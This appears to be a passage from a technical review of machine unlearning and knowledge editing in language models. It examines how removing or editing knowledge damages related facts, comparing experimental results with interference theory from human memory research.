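In this model, training on the full retain set during unlearning eventually restores agreement with a retrained model on every retained example, provided weight decay is close to zero. But it doesn't restore agreement on new examples. For instance, with two features, the only retained example might be (1, 0) and the forget example (0.8, 0.6). A model retrained on the retained example alone might have weights (2, 0). It would give that example a score of 2, or a probability of 88 percent, and a new example at (0.6, 0.8) a probability of 77 percent.

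Unlearning now has to keep the retained example's score at 2 while bringing the forget example's score to zero, which corresponds to 50 percent. The weights (2, −2.67) do this. The retained example stays at 88 percent, but the new example falls to 28 percent, so the model changes its answer on the new example. A developer who checked only the retain set would miss this damage.

Dolgova and Stich trace the problem to what they call target mismatch. In the example, the retrained model would have given the forget example 83 percent based on the retained data, but the random labels forced that figure to 50. Extra training on retained data can't remove that conflict, because the wrong target is still part of the objective. To get a better target, they train a small second network on the retained examples most similar to the forget set and use its predictions in place of random labels.

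### The same pattern in image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich then tested real networks on images. When they removed the handwritten digit 9, digits closer to 9 in the network's representation lost more accuracy relative to retraining, whether the method was gradient ascent or random labels. These digits have different answers from 9, so damage does not require a shared answer. This result fits poorly with the first-order account of gradient ascent, under which a similar cue with a different answer should be fairly safe. It fits better with the squared rule, under which any overlap does harm on average.

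In the experiment that removed half of the training pictures of couches, gradient ascent also made the network worse at recognizing the couch pictures it was supposed to keep. It recognized 66.6 percent of them, compared with 99.7 percent for the retrained network. Across all retained training pictures, the figures were 98.6 and 99.9 percent. The damage to couches barely affected this overall score because it averaged 100 classes.

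Random labels produced less damage, and its location didn't quite match the theory's prediction. Accuracy on retained couches was 88.2 percent, about 11 points below the retrained network's, while accuracy on new couches was 50.2 percent, almost the same as the retrained network's 49.6. In the two-feature case, the damage fell on the new example rather than the retained one. This mismatch doesn't refute the theorem, which describes a linear model trained to convergence, because the network tested was a deep one trained for 20 passes through the data. But it does mean that the theory can't yet predict which particular couches a real network will stop recognizing.

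The broader pattern held up better. Dolgova and Stich sorted pictures by their similarity to the deleted ones and found that the standard methods deviated most from retraining where similarity was high, for both retained and new pictures. They report the same pattern after deleting 90 percent of the couch pictures, with five other classes, and with a different type of network on pictures of house numbers.

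Their remedy also provides a rough test of whether the targets matter in addition to the overlap. When they trained the second network, which supplies the targets, on the nearest retained pictures, the unlearned network's accuracy was 97.4 percent on retained couches, 43.0 percent on new ones and 53.4 percent on deleted ones. When they instead trained the second network on randomly chosen retained pictures, it hardly ever recognized a couch and so supplied poor targets. The unlearned network's accuracy was then 97.6 percent on retained couches, 37.6 percent on new ones and 20.0 percent on deleted ones. The drop on new couches is only suggestive, because those results varied by about 4 to 6 points between runs. The drop on deleted couches is too large to be noise and left accuracy far below the retrained network's 47.4 percent, so poor targets can remove much more than retraining would.

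### Changing the overlap itself

All of these image experiments used the similarity between examples that was already in the data. Close neighbors may also be harder or less well learned, and either could make them more fragile. Showing that overlap causes damage requires an experiment that changes the overlap while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7 percent of the text, were the target for unlearning. They treated medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent topics and everything else as material to retain.

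To vary the entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology. Biology articles update only these reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved parts off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual. The six models used masking for the final 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of their training steps.

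Three measures of the models' internal representations confirmed that more masking separated biology further from the other topics. Most of the separation appeared between 40 and 60 percent masking, so in practice the experiment compares a more entangled group of models with a less entangled one.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to unlearn biology from each model. The first combined weighted gradient ascent with training on the retain set. The second, weight divergence regularization, trained on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third was RMU. The researchers compared the models when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. They measured collateral damage as the rise in loss on retained text from each model's starting point.

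| Method | Retain cost in the least entangled models, compared with the most entangled | Cost on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | same ordering, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear ordering |

The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing because it is large and appears in both columns. The adjacent topics are the more demanding test because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them to protect them, much like virology in Yi-34B. For RMU, the fourfold difference is between very small numbers, since its damage to retained knowledge was about a hundredth of that from weight divergence regularization. The model with 20 percent masking also broke the expected order,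 performing about as well as the least entangled group. Wybitul and colleagues think that RMU's effects on adjacent topics may be too small to rank. That is plausible, but it means there is no clear result on the closest topics for the method that developers have used on hazardous biology.

They also caution that changing the training procedure may have altered properties of the model other than entanglement. Localization is an obvious candidate, because masking was designed to concentrate a topic in a few chosen weights. Unlearning might do less harm because biology has a small, definite location, regardless of how much its representations overlap with those of other topics. The five repetitions behind each result also repeated only the unlearning, not the original training, so they don't measure how much two models with the same amount of masking would differ.

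This is still better causal evidence than a correlation between similarity and damage, because the text and the unlearning algorithms stayed the same across models. Developers should not necessarily eliminate overlap, since it can also help a model generalize. French reports that early networks with sparser, less overlapping representations forgot less but generalized worse to new examples. What a model learns about one virus can help it with another only if the two share some structure. Whether measurements of this structure can predict damage in an existing model is a separate question.

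### Overwriting without a retrieval stage

Interference theory and the network results agree that overlap causes loss, but they differ over what happens to the old knowledge.

Response competition requires an intact memory of NORTH, but a network has no separate record of NORTH. It produces the answer from its weights, which the update has changed. McCloskey and Cohen's network tended to give second-list answers to first-list questions, which looks like competition, but it did so even with a code telling it which list to use. In contrast, when Barnes and Underwood asked people for both answers, they could often give both.

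However, networks sometimes retain traces of overwritten knowledge. French describes a measure called savings, which is how much faster a network relearns old material than it first learned it. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have completely forgotten material could often relearn it very quickly. According to French, later work found cases in which the forgetting was more complete.

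Savings in people suggest a memory that is still there but hard to retrieve. Savings in networks have a simpler explanation, which is that the weights are still close to values that worked. In the linear model, gradient ascent on f moves the weights in a single direction, so relearning f moves them back and also repairs q, even though no intact memory of q was blocked by a stronger competitor.

By the same reasoning, repairing the damage is risky. The overlap between two gradients is symmetric, so if unlearning f harms q, a small training step on q should also lower the loss on f. To the extent that the first-order rule applies to a large model, retraining it on ordinary virology would tend to restore some of the dangerous biology it had unlearned.

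If a lost answer returned under a different prompt, with the weights unchanged, that would be better evidence of a retrieval problem than fast relearning is. It still wouldn't show that the network has a separate retrieval stage like the one in theories of human memory. A different prompt changes activations throughout the network, and the update may have damaged one route to the answer more than another.

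## Does damage shrink with distance from the removed knowledge?

In memory experiments, people forget more of what they first learned when the new material resembles it more closely, and on Osgood's surface interference is zero when the cues are unrelated. If the same pattern holds for unlearning, knowledge close to the forget set should be damaged most and distant knowledge only a little. None of the following studies makes this comparison between human memory and unlearning. The prediction allows for some loss everywhere, like the small loss in people who learn new pairs with unrelated cues.

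### Neighboring exam subjects

The 2024 results on hazardous knowledge fit the prediction fairly well. Li and colleagues trained Yi-34B and a smaller open model, Zephyr-7B, to unlearn dangerous biology and hacking at the same time. They then tested the models on two ordinary MMLU subjects near each target. In the table, the margin is accuracy minus the 25 percent expected from guessing.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B accuracy | Margin lost | Yi-34B accuracy | Margin lost |
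|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | all | 56.6 → 27.7 | 91% |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 2% | 88.2 → 81.9 | 10% |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 34% | 84.0 → 46.0 | 64% |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 12% | 67.0 → 52.0 | 36% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 4% | 72.9 → 69.0 | 8% |

In both fields, both models lost more on the subject closer to the target and little on MMLU as a whole. The damage reached further in computing than in biology, since Yi-34B lost over a third of its margin in general computer science. This may be because the forget set for hacking came from GitHub, where passages about attacks probably have a lot in common with ordinary programming.

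Li and colleagues also removed three school subjects from Zephyr-7B, using textbooks as the forget sets. Removing international and professional law cut accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3 to 32.4 percent, a loss of 84 percent of its margin above guessing. Removing economics cut econometrics from 45.6 to 36.8 percent. But removing physics barely affected mathematics, which went from 34.6 to 33.5 percent, even though physics depends on it. Mathematics accuracy started only about 10 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. Li and colleagues had also stripped most equations from the textbooks, so the forget text may not have been close to a mathematics exam, however close the two subjects are in a curriculum.

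The pattern also depends on the method. Li and colleagues tested some older methods on Zephyr-7B, including LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers. LLMU lowered virology scores by 12.1 points and MMLU as a whole by 13.3. Subtracting the general loss from the loss on the neighbor, as memory experiments do with control groups, leaves no extra damage to virology. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, lowered virology by 12.0 points, college biology by 16.7 and MMLU as a whole by 17.0. For Li and colleagues' own method, the same subtraction leaves 28 points of extra damage to virology. Of these three methods, only theirs, which removed the dangerous biology, produced the human pattern. The other two removed much less of it and harmed the whole model.

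### Distance as search rank

A few exam subjects give only a crude measure of distance. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to measure damage over a long range of distances. They define the ripple effect at distance x as the average drop in accuracy, or another performance measure, over all topics at that distance, which gives a curve of damage against distance.

The benchmark starts from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. A language model reduced each question to a topic, so one about how anthrax makes its toxin became *Bacillus anthracis*. A search engine then ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to that topic by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each page's content. An article's rank is its distance from the topic. For every fifth article in the ranking, language models extracted facts and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. The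 benchmark has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

Rinberg and colleagues give examples of what the ranks mean for one topic, the influenza B virus:

| Search rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza, H3N2 |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Enterovirus, rhinovirus |
| 100 to 250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250 to 500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
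| 500 and above | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (a database program) |

They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using unlearned models that another team had released. Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Five methods act on the model's activations: RMU, RMU with adversarial training, representation rerouting, representation noising and a projection method called PB&J. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate a model without knowledge of the subject, and tamper attack resistance (TAR) trains it to resist later attempts to restore the removed knowledge.

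The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance. All eight unlearned models did clearly worse at distance 1, and their accuracy generally recovered as distance increased. GradDiff and TAR had the largest drops near the target, more than 25 percent relative to the original model. The drops were more moderate for representation rerouting, PB&J, and RMU with adversarial training. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while the losses from GradDiff and TAR persisted across the whole range. Su and colleagues found the same pattern beyond this benchmark, with damage decaying with distance in every setting they tried.

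Some loss remained past rank 50, but articles at ranks 50 to 100 can still be about respiratory viruses, so rank 500 is a better test of distant damage. Rinberg and colleagues compared accuracy at ranks 1, 50 and 500 over eight stages of unlearning. Methods that reduced accuracy more near the target also tended to reduce it more at rank 500. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but under GradDiff it fell sharply in the early stages and then recovered, so a curve taken at a single stage may not be typical of its method.

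### What search rank gets wrong

Rank only puts articles in order, so articles at the same rank can be more closely related to one topic than to another. Rinberg and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the one at rank 400 may still be closely related, while a search on the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be drifting off topic at rank 50. Averaging over topics hides these differences.

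Ambiguous names cause errors too. The closest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. In fewer than 1 percent of cases, by the researchers' manual review, the search went badly wrong, as when it matched aerosol science with a list of academic databases. Mistakes like these put unrelated articles at low ranks, which makes damage near the target look smaller than it is.

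Overlapping neighborhoods distort the distant end of the curve. The methods removed all the dangerous biology at once, but the benchmark measures distance from one topic at a time. An article might rank third in the search for one topic and 600th in the search for another. Its loss then counts at both distances, which mixes damage to close neighbors into the distant averages. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each article only at its smallest distance, which would avoid the problem, but preferred the simpler average. Double counting may explain part of the small distant losses, but it is less likely to explain the large ones from GradDiff and TAR, because many of the most distant articles have nothing to do with biology.

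The unlearned models did badly on the WMDP questions, which count as distance 0, but answered far more questions correctly at distance 1. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "Bomb-Next-Door" problem. They suggest that current methods suppress particular surface forms but leave the underlying concepts largely intact, and that ambiguous words add some misleading neighbors.

An earlier result counts against part of this explanation. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as badly on these as on the public questions, although the training had used scientific papers and none of the questions. At least for that method, forgetting extended to unseen questions about the same hazards. The questions also come from different sources. Experts wrote the WMDP questions at distance 0, while a language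 model wrote the distance 1 questions from Wikipedia articles, and questions based on an encyclopedia are probably easier. The gap shows that a model can score low on WMDP and still know a lot about closely related topics, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from distance.

### Searching for failures

Averages can hide individual failures. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for "knowledge holes", which are harmless questions whose answers are not in the forget set and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term only for harmless inputs that the model represents in a similar way to the forget set, which excludes distant topics.

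Ko and colleagues used 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons as the forget set to test three methods on Mistral-7B: LLMU, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained text (GAKL), and NPO with ordinary training on retained text (NPOGD). They also tested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after unlearning dangerous biology. Ko and colleagues describe that model as using RMU.

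A language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from each forget set. For instance, it might take the word "mix" from an instruction about mixing chemicals and ask about cooking. This produced 161 adjacent questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. The table gives the share of answers that received a 1 after unlearning.

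| Method | Adjacent questions | Questions found by search | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The figures for adjacent questions support the first part of the prediction. None of these questions received a grade of 1 before unlearning, but between about a third and three quarters did afterwards, even though MMLU hardly changed. The often-cited 75.2 percent is the worst of the four results. These losses can vary a lot from run to run. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, training all the weights, the average grade on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.

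The 98.7 percent mostly measures how reliably known failures recur, and doesn't show how often an ordinary question would fail. Ko and colleagues trained a language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A valid question received the maximum reward of 10 if it produced gibberish, an invalid question got nothing, and a bonus encouraged variety. They then kept only questions that had received a 10. For RMU, filtering reduced 1,627 of these to 75. All 75 had already failed during the search, and 74 of them received the lowest grade in the final test.

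For RMU, the search mostly found more damage near the target rather than in unrelated topics. Ko and colleagues describe the searched questions in general as reaching beyond the forget set, but when they sorted the 75 by subject, the categories were viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. One question was how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

The evidence of distant damage comes from the other three methods. The questions that the search found for them covered cooking, folklore, entertainment and everyday life. The GAKL model produced gibberish when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPOGD model did the same when asked how to catch a butterfly. The original model received the lowest grade on at most 1 percent of these questions, so they were not impossible to answer. Removing 50 harmful examples broke answers on topics that no ordinary measure of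 distance would put close to drugs or weapons.

MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, is a better guide to how common such damage is because its questions were not selected for failure. Its score fell from 6.70 to 5.08 after LLMU, 5.49 after GAKL and 6.04 after NPOGD, but only from 7.26 to 6.96 after RMU. The first three methods therefore caused some distant loss that was widespread enough to lower scores on an ordinary test, though it was much milder than the near-total failure on the questions found by searching for failures. Scores on MMLU, which only requires choosing among four answers, mostly did not reflect this loss.

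Failures on distant questions can also appear before grades fall on most adjacent ones. At step 400 of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 54 percent of the forget set, and its average grade on adjacent questions was 7.2, almost the same as before unlearning. The search could already find questions on which the average grade was only 1.7. A developer who checked only adjacent questions at that point would have concluded that the update was safe. By step 740, harmful answers had stopped and the average grade on adjacent questions had fallen to 3.4.

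Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the failures they had found. Ordinary training on good answers restored the adjacent questions, but harmful answers returned on 10 percent of the forget set. When they instead trained the model to match the original model's outputs, harmful answers returned on 90 percent. Overlapping gradients imply this risk, because the same overlap that lets unlearning damage adjacent answers can let repairing those answers restore the harmful ones. However, matching the original model on questions from many topics may simply undo the unlearning update. The researchers searched again after each repair and still found failures.

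### Links in a knowledge graph

Distance can also be measured using explicit relations between facts. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses Wikidata, a public database of entities connected by labeled links. If the removed fact is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, the test might check whether the model still knows that he was born in Germany. The two answers must be more than three links apart, and the relations must belong to different families, so that the model can't work out the removed fact from the retained one.

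The retained facts are therefore many links away from the removed knowledge but share its subject, Einstein. In terms of the memory experiments, the cues overlap and the answers are unrelated, though Dahal and colleagues don't make this comparison. Osgood's surface predicts interference in that case, no matter how many links separate the answers.

Dahal and colleagues scored answers by how much of their wording matched the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect match. On Mistral-7B, the score on retained facts fell from 0.65 to 0.37 after AlphaEdit and 0.22 after WISE, two knowledge-editing methods, but rose to 0.72 after NPO. On Llama-3-8B, NPO raised it from 0.73 to 0.94. The models probably hadn't learned anything new about these facts, since Dahal and colleagues had tried to keep only questions that the models could already answer. More likely, fine-tuning brought the wording of the models'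 answers closer to that of the correct answers. The score can also fall without any loss of knowledge. Instructing Llama-3-8B to say that it didn't know lowered the score to 0.27, although its weights hadn't changed.

Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that distance in the graph doesn't guarantee distance inside the model, so they also measured how similarly the model represented retained and removed facts. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85 for the quarter of retained facts least similar to the removed ones, and 0.75 for the most similar quarter. Because both figures were measured after unlearning, part of the gap may have existed before it. The gap is still in the predicted direction, and it appeared among facts that the graph had already classified as distant.

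In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared each answer after unlearning with the original model's answer to the same question. They found larger changes for retained examples that the model represented more similarly to the forget set. They used RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real-world entities such as Stephen King. NPO lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on neighboring facts from 87.6 to 72.1, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.3 to 62.8 percent. This is close to the pattern the human findings predict, but Ko and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a steady MMLU score proves distant knowledge is intact.

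During unlearning, Xu and colleagues also gave more weight to practice on the retained examples closest to the forget set. The score on neighboring facts rose by about 6 points with each of two training algorithms. The average score for remembering the target barely changed, but its component for adversarial questions rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with one algorithm and from 31.5 to 34.0 with the other. Protecting close neighbors may therefore have made the removed knowledge slightly easier to extract.

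### Why the distant part fails

The first part of the prediction holds across exam subjects, search ranks and similarity inside the model, at least for methods that removed their target without harming the whole model. The second part fails as a general rule because GradDiff, TAR and LLMU all damaged distant knowledge, although RMU damaged it much less on the broad tests.

The theory that explains local damage doesn't imply that distant knowledge is safe. Dahal and colleagues prove a simple version of the local effect. Suppose an update of size ‖Δθ‖ moves the model's representation of the removed fact by ‖Δz_f‖, and d is the distance in representation between that fact and a neighbor. The neighbor's representation must then move by at least

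‖Δz_f‖ − L · d · ‖Δθ‖,

where L limits how quickly the effect of an update can vary between nearby inputs. With a movement of 1 and L · ‖Δθ‖ equal to 2, a neighbor at distance 0.1 must move by at least 0.8. At distance 0.5 the minimum reaches zero. Beyond that point, the formula allows the representation to stay where it is or to move a long way. Dahal and colleagues treat the result as also limiting damage to distant facts, but a minimum can't do that.

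In Dolgova and Stich's linear theory, distant damage can come from weight decay, which in long training runs on random labels eventually changes the output for every input, related or not. Weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause in every language model, but the distinction between damage that depends on similarity and damage that doesn't is useful more generally. Similarity may predict how much more damage a closely related subject suffers than an unrelated one, while the damage to the unrelated subject depends heavily on the method and how long it runs.

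Human similarity experiments do not estimate that general loss, so a developer has to measure it on open-ended questions from unrelated subjects. Even then, an average would not have shown that the model would fail the question about edible mushrooms.

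## Shared question forms and competing answers

Osgood's surface implies that a question from a remote subject should be at risk if it resembles a question in the forget set but has a different answer, while a fact on the same topic as the forget set could be fairly safe. This is a more specific prediction than damage that fades with distance from the forgotten topic.

### Two ways to share a cue

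In the question "What is the capital of Japan?", the subject (Japan) and the relation (capital) together form the cue, and the object (Tokyo) is the answer. Another fact can share either half of that cue. If a developer trains a model to give a new answer to this question, the surface makes these predictions:

| Other question | Answer | What it shares with the original | Predicted interference |
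|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima | relation and wording | yes |
| What is the currency of Japan? | yen | subject | yes |
| Which city hosted the 1964 Summer Olympics? | Tokyo | topic and old answer | little |

This mapping is an analogy with the memory experiments and appears in none of the studies below. The theory also provides no way to compare sharing the relation half of a cue with sharing the subject half, so it can't predict whether the fact about Lima or the one about the yen is more at risk.

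### Questions with the same form

*Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) provides the most direct test of shared wording. It has Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn 150 questions and answers about ten famous people, then tests the model on three sets of neighboring questions. If the forget set includes J. K. Rowling, the domain set covers people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. The entity set covers people whose Wikipedia pages and hers link to each other, such as Emma Watson. The syntactically similar set takes a question form from the forget set, such as "When was X born?", and applies it to someone unrelated, such as Nelson Mandela.

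To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates, organizations, titles and awards with a placeholder. They then counted the single-character changes needed to turn one question into the other (the Levenshtein distance) and computed

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer question.

Questions that scored 0.75 or above counted as similar. Every question in the domain and entity sets had to score 0.4 or below against the forget set, so that these sets shared a topic with the forget set but not a question form.

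The formula measures spelling, which is only a rough guide to the relation a question asks about. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" ask for different facts but score 0.89, because they differ by only two character edits out of 19. "What is {X}'s date of birth?" asks for the same fact as the first question but can't score above 0.64 against it, because it is ten characters longer.

Chang and Lee compared four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, training toward "I don't know", and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a reply like "I don't know" to the original answer. They tuned each method until it reached a similar level of forgetting, between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale where the original model scored 0.30. Without this step, a method could appear to do less damage just because it had removed less. For the neighbors, they averaged four measures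 of answer quality and reported the loss relative to the starting score. The percentages below are calculated from the scores in their appendix.

| Method | Entity set | Domain set | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Questions with the same form lost the most under every method. They started with the highest average score and ended with the lowest, so the result doesn't depend on using a relative measure. It also held when Chang and Lee varied the training settings, two for each method. The entity and domain sets did not differ consistently.

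But the extra loss is only about 3 to 9 points over the worse of the other two sets, and every set lost at least 42 percent, so most of the damage also reached questions with a different form. None of the three sets is a distant control, so the table doesn't show how much of the shared loss comes from the related topic and how much from general harm to the model.

Chang and Lee also found the heaviest losses on questions that shared both their form and a profession or personal link with the forget set. But when they applied the same question forms to companies, creative works, fictional characters and products, gradient ascent lowered scores by 79 to 84 percent, compared with 51 percent for people. They take this as evidence that form matters more than topic, since the forget set contained only people. If topic adds to the damage, though, as the first result suggests, scores on questions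 about people should have fallen more. The model may have learned the other facts less firmly, as its starting scores on them were lower. Their appendix also lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four of these categories, which suggests a copying error.

The results from the second model are weaker evidence. Chang and Lee repeated the experiment on TOFU's fictitious authors with Llama-2-7b-chat, using 34 questions in each neighbor set. Their text reports the same pattern, but the scores in the appendix don't show it. After gradient ascent, questions with the same form lost 35 percent and the domain set lost 42 percent. After DPO, the losses were 42 and 55 percent, and after NPO they were about equal. Either swapped columns or a failure to replicate would explain the contradiction, so only the result on real people is usable.

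### Does the effect survive rewording?

If the damage depended only on the exact words, rephrasing a question should avoid it. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and again compared neighbors that had originally shared a form with the forget set with those that had not. The first group still lost more after gradient ascent, 56 percent compared with 49 percent, and the other methods gave gaps of 2 to 9 points in the same direction. They conclude that the forgetting reflects meaning as well as syntax.

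This evidence is weaker than it looks. After gradient ascent, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.310 and 0.313. Their relative losses differ because the first group started at 0.702 and the second at 0.617. If the update pushes all scores toward the same low value, whichever group starts higher will lose more.

### Protecting questions by their form

The same researchers then added a retain set to each method and varied which neighbors it contained. A retain set of questions with the same form as the forget set best protected performance on such questions. Compared with the other two retain sets, it preserved on average 14.7 percentage points more of the original score on these questions when the method used ordinary training on the retain set, and 7.35 points more when the method penalized departures from the original model's outputs. It usually protected domain and entity neighbors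 about as well as the other retain sets did.

The average pattern did not hold for NPO with ordinary training, where practice on the domain set protected same-form questions slightly better than practice on same-form questions did. Protection was also partial. Across the four methods with ordinary training, same-form questions still lost an average of 47 percent of their score, compared with 66 percent without a retain set.

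Chang and Lee do not describe splitting each set into practice and test questions, so part of the gain may come from rehearsing the tested answers. If the gain does extend to unrehearsed questions, it is hard to explain with interference theory, because learning Mandela's birth date pairs a familiar cue with another answer. According to Osgood's surface, this should slightly harm memory for Einstein's birth date.

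*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) recommends mixing several kinds of neighbors in the retain set, because using only one kind gave a worse balance between forgetting and preserving. The generated questions all had a similar form, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of form.

### Facts about the same subject

The subject is the other half of the cue. Editing a model's answer about Japan's capital should not change its answer about Japan's currency. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tests whether an edit spares a subject's unrelated relations, and calls this test relation specificity. Editing studies usually change only one relation per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) warns that this can miss disturbances among several facts about the same subject.

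Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, separated neighboring facts that should change with an edit from those that should not. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed changed correctly. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7 percent went from right to wrong.

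Their analysis also helps explain why the outcomes occur together. Many editors treat a layer as a store in which a key, the layer's activations for a prompt, retrieves an output. Let k be the key of the edited fact and r the change the developer wants in its output. The editor adds a matrix Δ to the weights such that Δk = r. Any neighbor's key can be written as a·k + e, where e is at right angles to k, so the neighbor's output changes by

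a·r + Δe.

If a is 0.8 and the edit has no effect on e, the neighbor receives 80 percent of the change. That helps if the neighboring fact should change in the same direction and does harm if it should stay the same. The pattern matches Osgood's surface, though Huang and colleagues don't draw this parallel.

Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits into thirds by three measures taken beforehand. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key and when their keys were tightly clustered. The pattern was clearest for clustering. Greater similarity between gradients was associated with more of the desired changes but had a weaker link to damage. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, as the researchers say.

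One of their experiments is closer to an intervention. Their own editing method penalizes large changes, especially when the edited key is close to keys that should be preserved. Removing this penalty when editing Llama 3 lowered the relation-specificity score from 72.4 to 56.1 but barely affected the updating of related facts. However, the penalty also limits changes far from any preserved key, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of closeness.

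### Facts learned in one passage

Two facts about the same subject can be easy or hard to separate, depending on how the model learned them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained models on 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. In one version of the training data, each fact had its own short texts. In another, a single paragraph combined all the facts about one person, for instance that Richard Perry was born in Maryland, works as an airline pilot and is married to Parker Ross. A third version kept the paragraph but gave each fact its own sentence. The researchers then removed the same 100 randomly chosen facts from each model.

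To score the result, they ran each method at increasing strength and plotted the retained knowledge against the remaining target knowledge, each as a share of its starting value. The area under this curve is 0.5 when the model loses both at the same rate, and higher when it loses the target faster. The ranges below cover two methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, each with one or three wordings of the facts to be removed. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

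| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 |
| One paragraph, facts intertwined | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 |
| One paragraph, a sentence per fact | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |

When the facts were intertwined, the methods removed the target barely faster than everything else. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity. Because the subjects, relations and answers were the same in all three versions, no measure of distance between the facts themselves could have predicted the difference.

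Removing every fact about ten people, so that the forget set matched whole paragraphs, gave scores of 0.55 to 0.59 on these two models. That is better than removing single facts from intertwined paragraphs, but the comparison is less controlled because the targets differ.

Wu and colleagues suggest that intertwined wording links the facts as the model learns them, possibly because it stores them all under the person's name. In the human experiments, linking an old answer to a new one protected the old one from interference. In these models, linked facts seem to be lost together instead. The two findings don't strictly conflict, since people were adding an answer while the models were losing one, but they are a reason not to assume that integration protects knowledge from unlearning. Like TOFU, this experiment relies on invented people and brief fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to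 knowledge such as virology.

### When a correct answer is only outranked

Response competition differs from all of these mechanisms because the old memory stays intact. A clear machine version of it appears in knowledge graph embedding models, which are simpler than language models and read no text. They represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers, compute a score for every possible fact, and answer a query by ranking the candidates.

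Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, give the example of Marie Curie's occupation. Suppose the model ranks *chemist* too low and *physicist* tenth. An edit to the numbers for *chemist* lifts it into the top ten, and *physicist* drops to eleventh even though its score hasn't changed. Because *chemist* is a candidate for everyone's occupation, it may also rise in the ranking for Einstein and push a correct answer out of the top ten.

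They tested 300 such edits on each of two models and counted an edit as damaging if a correct answer fell out of the top ten. A conventional check, limited to known facts that use the edited numbers, found no damage from any edit. Yet 243 edits in one model and 238 in the other displaced another correct answer to the same query. Across all queries with the same relation, 262 edits in the first model and 259 in the second did damage.

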